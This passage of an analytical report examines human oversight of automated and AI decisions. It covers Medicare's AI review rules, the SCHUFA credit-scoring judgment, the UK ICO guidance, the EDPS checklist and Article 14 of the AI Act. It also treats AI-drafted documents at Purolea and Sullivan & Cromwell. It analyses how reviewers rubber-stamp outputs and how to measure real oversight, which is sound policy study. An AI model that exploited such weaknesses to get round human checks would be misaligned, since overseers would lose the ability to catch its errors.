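The rule gives more protection than the newer state laws on insurers, because it ties the decision to the patient's condition on a particular date, which an auditor can check against the nursing notes. But it only bars ending cover on the basis of the forecast "alone", so a medical director who knows the forecast, reassesses the patient and agrees with it has complied, even if the forecast decided a close case. The rule also does not prohibit targets for coordinators. An auditor who checked one file at a time could find a plausible clinical reason in each and still miss a pattern of stays ending on the predicted day.

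Medicare has since introduced AI into its traditional programme, where insurers do not manage the care. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI and other software to review requests for selected treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or abuse, such as skin substitutes and some implanted nerve stimulators. Software may support an approval, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. UnitedHealth describes its own process similarly and says that only a physician can refuse cover.

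The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. This gives them a reason to set targets for their clinicians, even if the clinicians never receive any of the money. Savings are also a poor measure of whether the reviews work, because a wrongful refusal saves Medicare as much as a correct one. To learn whether it is paying for correct refusals or wrongful ones, the agency will have to re-examine refusals that nobody challenged. It could also ask the companies for their clinicians' performance targets.

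## Credit scoring and the European test of a real human decision

Medicare's rule stops an insurer from ending cover on the basis of a forecast alone. Since 2018, European data-protection law has set a similar limit on important decisions of every kind, including loans. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2023, the EU's highest court made it harder for lenders to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each refusal. The case concerned a company that scores people but does not lend to them.

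### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy people are. It uses facts about a person to calculate a score that estimates how likely they are to, for example, repay a loan. The method assumes that a person will behave like others with similar characteristics.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

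After the data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to deal with someone.

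Article 22 applies only when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. On the effects, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

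The CJEU therefore placed the decision at the point where the outcome was effectively settled, before anyone at the bank dealt with the application. It did not ask whether a bank employee had read OQ's file. If a bank nearly always follows the score, the score remains within Article 22 even when an employee signs the refusal.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, commented that it was less clear that a score could count as a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. So the same score could be an automated decision when it goes to a bank that follows it mechanically, but not when it goes to one that treats it as one factor among many. The scoring agency may not know which kind of bank it is supplying, and the CJEU gave no percentage above which reliance becomes "strong".

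### The gap between two companies

The CJEU read the rule broadly mainly because OQ might otherwise have been unable to get an explanation from anyone. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give her that information. The bank might have to, but it generally would not have the information, because SCHUFA had not disclosed how it weighed the factors. SCHUFA would also not be subject to the GDPR's limits on when automated decisions are allowed, even though its score largely determined the outcome.

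The CJEU also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody invokes the right. The prohibition does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. SCHUFA's position depended on whether a German law on scoring was a valid authorisation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, which had serious doubts.

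In a later judgment, in February 2025, the CJEU required companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). A company that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to the authority or court, and cannot simply refuse to answer. Such an explanation would help someone like OQ find an error in her data, which a reviewer at the bank could not do from the score alone.

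### Token involvement

For a decision made within one organisation, the main question is usually whether a person took a real part in it. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, summarised its own and European guidance on this. It said that reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh up and interpret the recommendation and have the "authority and competence" to go against it, and their involvement must be more than a "token gesture".

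The same year, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO said that the law may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement alone is not enough, since a reviewer can study every case and still agree.

The largest fine under Article 22 so far concerned decisions in which, according to the regulator, no person took part. In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about how it profiled them, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that the investigation began with a complaint on behalf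 of 171 French drivers. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and, the authority found, permanently removed some with low customer ratings.

Uber plans to appeal, and the dispute is partly about whether people were involved in removing drivers. Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report, says Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals and argues that the fine is disproportionate because the company removed only 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021. News reports differ on whether the practices began in 2018 or 2020. If Uber's staff did review the removals, its best evidence would be records of what they looked at and how often they decided to keep a driver.

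### The UK's looser rule

The UK has had a different rule since 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The ICO describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Organisations can now generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change does not apply to earlier decisions.

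The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whether a person was meaningfully involved can determine whether a decision is lawful in the EU, but in the UK it usually determines only whether the safeguards apply. British lenders therefore have less reason to employ someone merely to sign decisions, because they can admit that a decision is automated and comply with the safeguards. Some will still prefer to have someone sign, since this appears to spare them from explaining decisions and handling challenges.

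The ICO published draft guidance on the new rule on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version was due in the summer, but on 13 November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, but the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Until the final guidance appears, the March draft is the best guide to the regulator's view.

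In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the relevant chapter of the draft, the ICO lists five things that a human reviewer should do or have:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

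Reviewers should meet these criteria every time they make a decision about a person, and the organisation should record how they were involved. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement.

Spot checks are not enough either. If a lender's staff examine one application in ten, the decisions on the other nine are still solely automated. This conflicts with the often practical remedy of concentrating reviewers' time on doubtful cases. A British lender can still do that if it applies the safeguards to the rest, while a lender in the EU would need one of the three exceptions.

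In one of the ICO's examples, a bank makes an automated decision when it uses a profile of a customer's spending and repayments to set a credit limit, with no human review unless the customer objects. In another, a shop's software rejects a type of payment card, which is not an automated decision because the software only applies a rule that a person chose in advance. By the same reasoning, refusing a loan to a child under a lender's age rule would probably not be an automated decision, but refusing one to an applicant who scores below 600 would be if software calculated the score by evaluating the applicant.

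The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is less helpful. A clocking-in system records that an employee has repeatedly been late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The example assumes that the manager's review is real, which an organisation would have to prove. It would also fit a manager who spent two seconds on each case and had never decided against a warning.

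Many organisations seem to misjudge whether their decisions count as solely automated. Alongside the draft, the ICO published a report on recruitment, based on conversations with about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its main finding, that many employers using automated recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions", often without realising it. The employers took part voluntarily, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026), so the finding cannot show how common the problem is. Employers who knew their review was nominal would probably have been less willing to talk to a regulator, so the problem may be more common than the report suggests.

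### Twelve assumptions and a checklist

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has tried to explain why organisations misjudge their own human review. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes 12 assumptions that the EDPS considers mistaken or too optimistic. The EDPS supervises the EU's institutions, so its advice does not bind banks, but banks face much the same problems. The examples in this table apply the assumptions to an invented lender.

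| Assumption | How it could fail at a lender |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was designed for | An applicant has just moved from abroad and has no local credit history |
| It will pass unusual cases to a person | It scores that applicant like any other |
| It does not influence the reviewer's judgement | The officer sees "refuse" and looks for reasons to refuse |
| Supervised decisions are not automated | The officer signs whatever the score indicates |
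| The reviewer has authority to decide | A manager blocks most loans that go against the score |
| People and systems do better together | The officer mostly overrules the score when it is right |
| The reviewer has the means to override | Accepting takes one click, while overriding takes an email to another department |
| Explanations improve review | "High debt" sounds convincing, but the debt is someone else's |
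| Review makes up for a faulty system | The model underrates a whole group, which no single file reveals |
| The reviewer knows what to do | The lender has no guidance on when to override |
| The reviewer is able to do it | The officer has 200 files to finish by five o'clock |
| The reviewer has the right intentions | The officer's bonus depends on avoiding defaults |

The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested the last assumption in lending and hiring. In the study, 1,400 professionals made decisions with recommendations from either an AI system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Even reviewers who are competent and free to intervene may therefore leave a system's unfairness uncorrected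 if they think their employer benefits from it.

Reviewers can lack authority, as they did in England in 2020. The exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

The EDPS says that an organisation whose staff depend strongly on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were acting alone and build its safeguards accordingly. This resembles the CJEU's approach in the SCHUFA case, since both depend on how much the recommendation determines the outcome.

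In 2026, the EDPS turned its advice into a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for EU institutions. It asks whether an organisation:

- measures how often reviewers override the system and how many errors they detect
- limits the number of cases per shift and keeps reviewers free of other tasks
- tests reviewers' decisions without the system's help
- plants simulated errors and records how quickly and accurately reviewers respond
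- has more than one person independently check decisions with legal or other major effects
- lets reviewers halt the whole system without fear of reprisal
- audits a sample of decisions, including favourable and unfavourable ones

Most of these questions ask whether a procedure exists. The checklist sets no minimum result, so an organisation could tick the box for planting errors to test its reviewers even if they missed nearly all of them. Leaving out a minimum is reasonable because the EDPS says the checklist is for self-assessment and is not a formal test of compliance. But anyone relying on a completed checklist should also ask for the measurements.

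The EDPS also says that an organisation should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. A high override rate therefore suggests a poor system, but a very low one may mean that nobody is really reviewing its output.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Unlike the GDPR, the EU's AI Act sets out how the developer of a scoring system must make it reviewable. These rules apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If a bank buys a scoring model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but a bank that builds its own model is both.

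Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
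- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The provider must build oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Article 14 does not require a second person to check credit decisions, though for most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

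This division addresses a weakness in data-protection law, which holds the lender responsible for review even if the software it bought gives its staff nothing to review. But Article 14 mostly covers what the overseer is able to do. A provider can supply a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and an override button without showing that loan officers catch errors when they use them. Making overseers aware of automation bias is also a weak remedy, since clinicians in experiments have copied an AI's mistakes while denying that it misled them.

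Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply whether or not a person makes the final decision, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee sign off on the decision. However, they apply only to AI, and some simple statistical formulas may fall outside the Act's definition, whereas Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data.

Lenders do not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Until December 2027, credit applicants in the EU depend mainly on the GDPR and on national and consumer-credit law.

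### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some demanded meaningful oversight. According to Green, research shows that people cannot reliably do what any of the three approaches expects of them. They struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is, and they follow wrong advice and override correct advice.

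Green also argues that ineffective oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. A government agency that could not defend an algorithm on its own merits can defend it by promising that a person will have the last word. If something goes wrong, that person becomes a moral crumple zone for the agency and the software company. Green would therefore require the agency, before using an algorithm, to justify it and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review and approve the plan.

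The claim about people's abilities is too strong as a general rule. The child-welfare workers who overrode badly wrong scores, and the Swedish radiologists who found more cancers with AI, show that some arrangements work. This is an objection to abandoning human review altogether, but not to Green's proposal, under which an agency with such evidence could present it and go ahead.

Green argues that the oversight rule legitimises bad systems, but this assumes that officials would otherwise reject or improve them. Without the rule, officials might instead use the systems with no reviewer at all. The UK's 2025 Act suggests this could happen, since Parliament relaxed the restriction on automated decisions without requiring organisations to prove that their systems were good. However, an openly automated decision makes clear who is responsible for it, so an applicant can complain about the lender's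 model without first having to show that an employee's review was not a real one.

Johann Laux shares some of Green's distrust but would keep human overseers and design oversight on the assumption that they may be biased or mistaken. As the EDPS summarises his proposal, organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several of them in decisions, and publish the results of tests of their oversight. Courts could hold the organisations to account. Laux and Green agree on the most useful point, that an organisation should have evidence that its oversight works.

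People may also want a human to hear them for reasons other than accuracy. Someone refused a mortgage may reasonably feel entitled to put their case to a person who can respond. This is a better argument for the GDPR's right to contest a decision than for routine review of every file, since an employee who just approves a score never hears from the applicant. Applicants who contest a decision also give the reviewer information the system lacked, such as proof that a debt has been paid. But a right to contest helps only those who use it, and in American health insurance very few people appeal.

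Green wrote about government, and a private bank has no electorate to approve its credit model, though a regulator could partly take the electorate's place. The AI Act does only part of what Green wants. It sets requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management, so it does not rely on the overseer alone to make up for a bad system. However, it lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance and does not require them to publish evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.

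### The loan officer who accepts 98%

If a loan officer accepts 98% of a system's recommendations, a regulator might suspect that the officer is approving them without real review, while the lender might reply that the system is very good. The 2% override rate fits either explanation, as these three invented officers show. Each has reviewed 10,000 recommendations and overridden 200.

| Officer | System's errors | Errors caught | Correct recommendations reversed | Errors after review |
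|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good system | 200 | 180 | 20 | 40 |
| Careless, with a poor system | 1,500 | 150 | 50 | 1,400 |
| Overrides at random | 1,000 | 20 | 180 | 1,160 |

The third officer makes the lender's decisions worse but looks just as independent as the first. The EDPS cites a similarly ambiguous figure from Spain, where police followed a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence in 95% of cases. That figure is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show whether the officers were thinking for themselves.

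An override rate becomes more informative once the lender has a separate estimate of how often the system is wrong. If $o$ is the override rate and $e$ is the system's error rate, then the share of errors that the officer catches, $d$, cannot be higher than

$$d \le \frac{o}{e}.$$

An officer who overrides 2% of the system's decisions can catch at most about 13% of its errors if it is wrong 15% of the time, but might be catching all of them if it is wrong 2% of the time.

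Estimating $e$ is difficult in lending because a lender never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. A default does not prove that a loan was a mistake either, because lenders expect some reasonable loans to fail. It is more practical to count errors that someone could have identified at the time, such as another person's debt on the file, an income entered wrongly or a misapplied lending rule. To find them, a second officer can examine a random sample of complete files without seeing the system's recommendation or the first officer's decision.

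The lender should also count overrides of recommended approvals and recommended refusals separately. Suppose the system recommended 9,000 approvals and 1,000 refusals, and all 200 overrides turned approvals into refusals. The officer would have accepted 98% of all recommendations but 100% of the recommended refusals. The review would not have helped any of the applicants the system recommended refusing, who need it most. This breakdown would also show how strongly the lender relies on a low score, which was the central fact in OQ's case.

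An officer who very rarely overrides the system's refusals may be reaching the same conclusions independently. To check, the lender could hide the recommendation on 200 applications and compare the officer's decisions with the system's. If they still agreed on about 98%, as they usually do, the high agreement would not be evidence of copying. If they agreed on only 80%, the recommendation would seem to be changing the officer's answer in nearly one case in five. Someone would then have to re-examine the cases where they differed to find out whether the officer or the system was right.

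Planted errors measure the officer's vigilance more directly. Suppose the lender adds 50 fictional applications, each with a clear mistake that makes the recommendation wrong. An officer who catches 45 has a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%. One who catches 10 has a rate of 20%, with an interval of about 11% to 33%. A test of this size can easily distinguish the two officers, but it may overstate both detection rates if planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones.

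The lender's records can rule out some explanations without an experiment. An officer who handles 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which may be enough to check an income but not to read a year of bank statements. Logs can also show which documents the officer opened before deciding. The officer's recorded reasons for overrides should refer to facts about the applicant. If a manager reversed the last few overrides or reduced the officer's bonus for making them, the officer's authority to override is only formal.

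Setting a target for overrides in response would be a mistake. If the system in the table's first row is wrong 200 times in 10,000 and the lender demands an override rate of 5%, the officer must override 500 recommendations, and at least 300 of those overrides will be wrong.

If a lender's system is right 99% of the time and the officer accepts every result without looking, most applicants get the correct decision. Under the ICO's draft, the officer is still not meaningfully involved, because the criteria concern what the reviewer does, not how accurate the system is. In the UK, such a lender would do better to treat its decisions as automated, apply the safeguards and give the officer time for the cases that applicants contest. A lender in the EU could do the same only if one of the GDPR's exceptions applied. Otherwise, it would have to give the officer enough time, information and authority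 to make a real decision on every application.

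## AI-drafted documents at a drug maker and a law firm

Someone who reviews an AI-drafted document may have to check hundreds of separate statements, whereas a loan officer reviews a single recommendation. Two American cases came to light in April 2026. The FDA found that a drug maker had failed to review the manufacturing documents it had generated with AI. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell admitted filing a motion with citations that AI had invented, despite having written rules for checking AI output and a separate review of legal citations.

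### Purolea's manufacturing documents

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drug products in Livonia, Michigan, including two that it labelled as relief for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected the plant in October 2025, and the agency set out their findings in *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), dated 2 April. No court has tested those findings and, unlike Citigroup, Purolea did not agree to its regulator's findings in a settlement. But the investigators saw the plant themselves, and what they reported about AI came from Purolea's own statements.

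US manufacturing rules require every drug maker to have a *quality unit*, a group with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, finished products and the documents that control production. One such document is a *specification*, which lists the tests that an ingredient or product must pass and the acceptable results. For example, it might require a tablet to contain between 95% and 105% of the stated dose. A *master production record* is the recipe for a product, with the quantities, steps and checks along the way. Workers make each batch from a copy of this record, so one mistake in it can affect every batch. The rules therefore require one person to prepare and sign the record and a second to check it independently.

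Purolea told the investigators that it used AI agents to create its specifications, procedures and master production or control records. The FDA concluded that the company had failed to review these documents for accuracy and compliance, and that this failure broke the rule making the quality unit responsible for approving them.

The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without *process validation*, gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what the specification requires. A company typically does this by making several batches under close observation and testing them more heavily than usual. The owner replied that they had not known about the requirement because, in the FDA's paraphrase, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

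That omission is the only specific failing that the FDA attributes to the AI. The agency does not identify a wrong instruction or limit in any of the documents. It did not publish what Purolea asked the AI, so it is unclear whether the AI left the requirement out of an answer about drug law or the subject never came up.

The plant had many other problems, which limit what the case proves about AI. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outside. Purolea released products without testing them for harmful microbes and accepted ingredients based on suppliers' certificates it had not verified. It did not adequately test ingredients at risk of a type of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. Its quality unit failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. A company that ran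 its plant like this might well have done no better with documents from a consultant or a textbook. AI may have made matters worse by giving Purolea professional-looking paperwork that no one there understood, but the FDA's findings do not establish that.

Careful reading would not have been enough either, because the problem was an omission. An owner who had never heard of process validation could have read every page without noticing that anything was missing.

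If Purolea resumes production, the FDA requires an "authorized human representative" of its quality unit to review and clear any output from an AI agent. Michael Davis, the acting director of the FDA's drug centre, later said the reviewer must be an "expert", according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). "Expert" is the better word because the authority to approve a document does not help a reviewer notice what is missing from it.

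The National Law Review article also raises the question of how much review the FDA expects. If a company may review less once it has shown that its AI is reliable, it has a reason to test the AI properly. If every output needs a full review, AI saves less time, and quality staff who could be blamed for a violation have little reason to review less. Read literally, "any output" covers a suggested comma as well as a limit on a toxic ingredient. A more workable rule would base the depth of review on the harm an error could do.

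Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA wrote to it, but some of its products were still on the market and within their expiry dates. The FDA asked how the company would verify that these products met their specifications. It also advised Purolea to hire a qualified consultant if it resumes production, and to have the consultant audit the whole operation before the company tries to resolve its compliance status with the agency.

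### Europe's draft Annex 22

European regulators have drafted a more detailed rule. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, wrote a new annex on AI for the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The annex, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, deals mainly with "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

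For critical uses, manufacturers could use only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. The draft therefore excludes generative AI and large language models from these uses. In other work, qualified and trained staff would be responsible for ensuring that these models' output was suitable.

Purolea's use of AI would probably count as critical, because a master production record directly affects the product. But a manufacturer could argue that the AI only writes text for a person to approve, and that production depends on the approved document. The draft does not settle which reading is right. Under the manufacturer's reading, patients' safety depends entirely on how well that person reviews the document.

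The draft's most unusual provision concerns the reviewer. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because the model advises a human operator, the company must describe the operator's responsibility and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". It must also keep records of the reviews and may have to check every output, depending on the risk and how well it tested the model. Unlike Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers what an overseer must be able to do, this provision also covers how well the overseer does it.

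EU guidelines already require drug makers' staff who inspect sterile medicines by eye to requalify at least once a year, using samples with known defects. A company could test the people who review AI-drafted procedures in the same way, by giving them documents with deliberate mistakes.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes the provision as a trade in which the company may test the model less but has to document and monitor the reviewer as part of the process. He considers the reviewer requirement harder to meet, since few companies are as used to proving a reviewer's consistency as they are to testing software.

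A weakness of the trade is that monitoring the reviewer cannot make up for not knowing how often the model fails. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the model's errors. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, 1% of the final results will be wrong. But if the model is really wrong in 20% of cases and the company tested it too lightly to notice, 4% will be wrong.

Another clause would help with this by requiring a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A company would then have to measure its staff's accuracy before introducing the AI. Few of the organisations in the earlier cases seem to have had such a baseline.

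Bhandari also describes errors that a reviewer reading one document at a time could not reasonably have caught. A client's AI tool rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved manufacturing procedures. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. But when Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings, they found that one site had never received a high one. The model had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile". Those words did not appear in reports from this site, which packaged medicines. Some of the site's deviations should have been rated high-risk. The client is anonymous and nobody else can check the account, but the explanation is plausible. The client now requires a formal assessment before any new site uses the tool.

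The final version may not keep the draft's exclusion of generative AI. The draft received about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026), and industry associations asked to be allowed to use language models in critical work under a risk-based framework. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that many respondents opposed banning particular technologies outright.

The EMA responded with a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 about "guardrails", such as software that blocks or flags doubtful output. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked experts what human oversight a company would still need alongside guardrails, and whether it would be enough. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of the two would be enough.

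The agency had expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. The annex was still a draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online, so manufacturers do not yet have to follow it.

### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

Sullivan & Cromwell is one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms and advises OpenAI. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a British Virgin Islands company. The liquidators wanted the court's help under Chapter 15, the part of US bankruptcy law that deals with foreign insolvencies. They asked the judge to grant some of the orders before hearing the other side, when a judge depends most on the accuracy of a lawyer's citations.

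Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner spotted the problems. On 18 April, Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn that the motion contained *hallucinations*, meaning cases or other legal sources that AI had made up or misquoted. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related documents, including fixes to wrong page and volume numbers and to quotations that do not appear in the cited cases. Not all of the corrections were due to AI. Dietderich attributed some of the mistakes at least partly to manual error, and some corrections only tidied the format of references to human rights reports.

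The firm had at least two checks that should have caught the invented citations. The first was a rule in the office manual that lawyers must independently verify all AI-generated answers, citations and other work before sending anything to a court or client (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). Lawyers also had to complete two training modules, and the firm told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The second check was the firm's ordinary review of legal citations. Dietderich told the judge that the lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that the citation review had missed both the invented citations and the errors made manually.

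His letter is strong evidence that both checks failed, because a firm has no reason to invent such an embarrassment. His description of the firm's safeguards deserves more caution, since he was trying to limit the consequences. He did not explain why the citation review missed the errors.

Time pressure is one possible cause, since this was an emergency motion. The two checks may also have weakened each other. A lawyer who knows a colleague will review the citations has less reason to look them up, and the colleague may assume the lawyer has read the cases and check only the format of the citations. Above the Law suggests that people edit more lightly when they join late and start from an AI draft that looks finished, though it acknowledges that nobody outside the firm knows how much of the drafting was automated.

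A rough calculation suggests that the citation review was either very weak or incomplete. If it had caught nine in ten errors and left 40, the documents would have started with about 400. Even if only 10 of the 40 were serious, the documents would have started with about 100 serious errors, which is hard to believe of any draft a lawyer had looked at.

The firm tracked which lawyers had completed the training, but neither Above the Law nor Wilbur mentions any record of who had opened each cited case. With such a record, a supervisor could have seen before filing that the lawyers had skipped the first check. After the errors came to light, the firm re-examined all its filings in the case and found more clerical mistakes but no further AI errors. It told the judge it was considering improvements to its training and review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge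 for AI Hallucinations* (2026). More training seems unlikely to help much, because the firm had already told its lawyers exactly what to do.

Purolea had no working review and apparently nobody who knew what the documents should contain, while Sullivan & Cromwell had skilled lawyers, a written procedure and access to every case it cited. But nobody at the firm followed the procedure before filing, so it did not protect the court from the errors. The procedure did help afterward, because the firm could tell the court within two days of learning about the errors which rules its lawyers had broken and what needed correcting.

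The law firm also had an opponent with a strong motive to find its mistakes, and the opponent's lawyers found them within about a week. No opponent reads a drug maker's production records, so Purolea's customers had to rely on an inspection, which took place after the company had sold its products.

### What courts expect of lawyers

The English High Court dealt with two similar cases together in its *Ayinde* judgment of June 2025. In the first, a barrister representing a claimant against the London borough of Haringey cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included false citations. In the second, a claim against Qatar National Bank, a solicitor relied on his client's legal research. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist, and many of the others did not contain the words quoted or support the argument.

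The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also said that guidance alone was not enough, that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical measures, and that in future cases it would ask whether they had done so. Sullivan & Cromwell could have answered that question well by pointing to its manual, compulsory training and second check. A court would learn more by asking how a firm's leaders knew their lawyers were following the rules.

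Courts generally hold the lawyer who files a document responsible for it, whoever drafted it. In *Reddy v. Saroya*, a Canadian case Wilbur describes, an outside contractor had drafted an appeal document with invented citations. The Alberta Court of Appeal held that the lawyer "bears ultimate responsibility". The lawyer is not a moral crumple zone here, because a lawyer can look up every citation and refuse to sign.

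Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a database of such cases, had recorded more than a thousand by April 2026, according to Above the Law. The true number is presumably higher, because the database can include only invented citations that someone noticed. Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented citations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Wilbur cites a survey in which 63% of lawyers said they used AI at work, so there could be a great many. An increase in the count could mean that lawyers are making more of these errors or that judges and opponents have started looking for them.

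Fines may not be enough to change lawyers' behaviour. In 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers $5,000 for citing invented cases. If checking a document's citations takes five hours and a lawyer's time costs $500 an hour, the check costs $2,500. A lawyer who cared only about a $5,000 fine would then check the citations only if skipping the check carried more than a 50% chance of being fined. Damage to a firm's reputation and to its clients' cases is probably a stronger incentive.

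### Checking fluent text

A language model produces text that is likely to follow from what came before, without checking it against a source. When it invents a case, it usually includes plausible names, a court, a year and a page number, because real citations have them. A reviewer who judges a citation by whether it looks right will therefore often miss an invented one.

Human drafts often contain clues to their weak points. An author who is unsure of a rule may write vaguely, leave a gap or add a note asking someone to check it. AI can describe an invented case as confidently as a real one, which gives the reviewer no hint about where to look and makes automation bias harder to resist.

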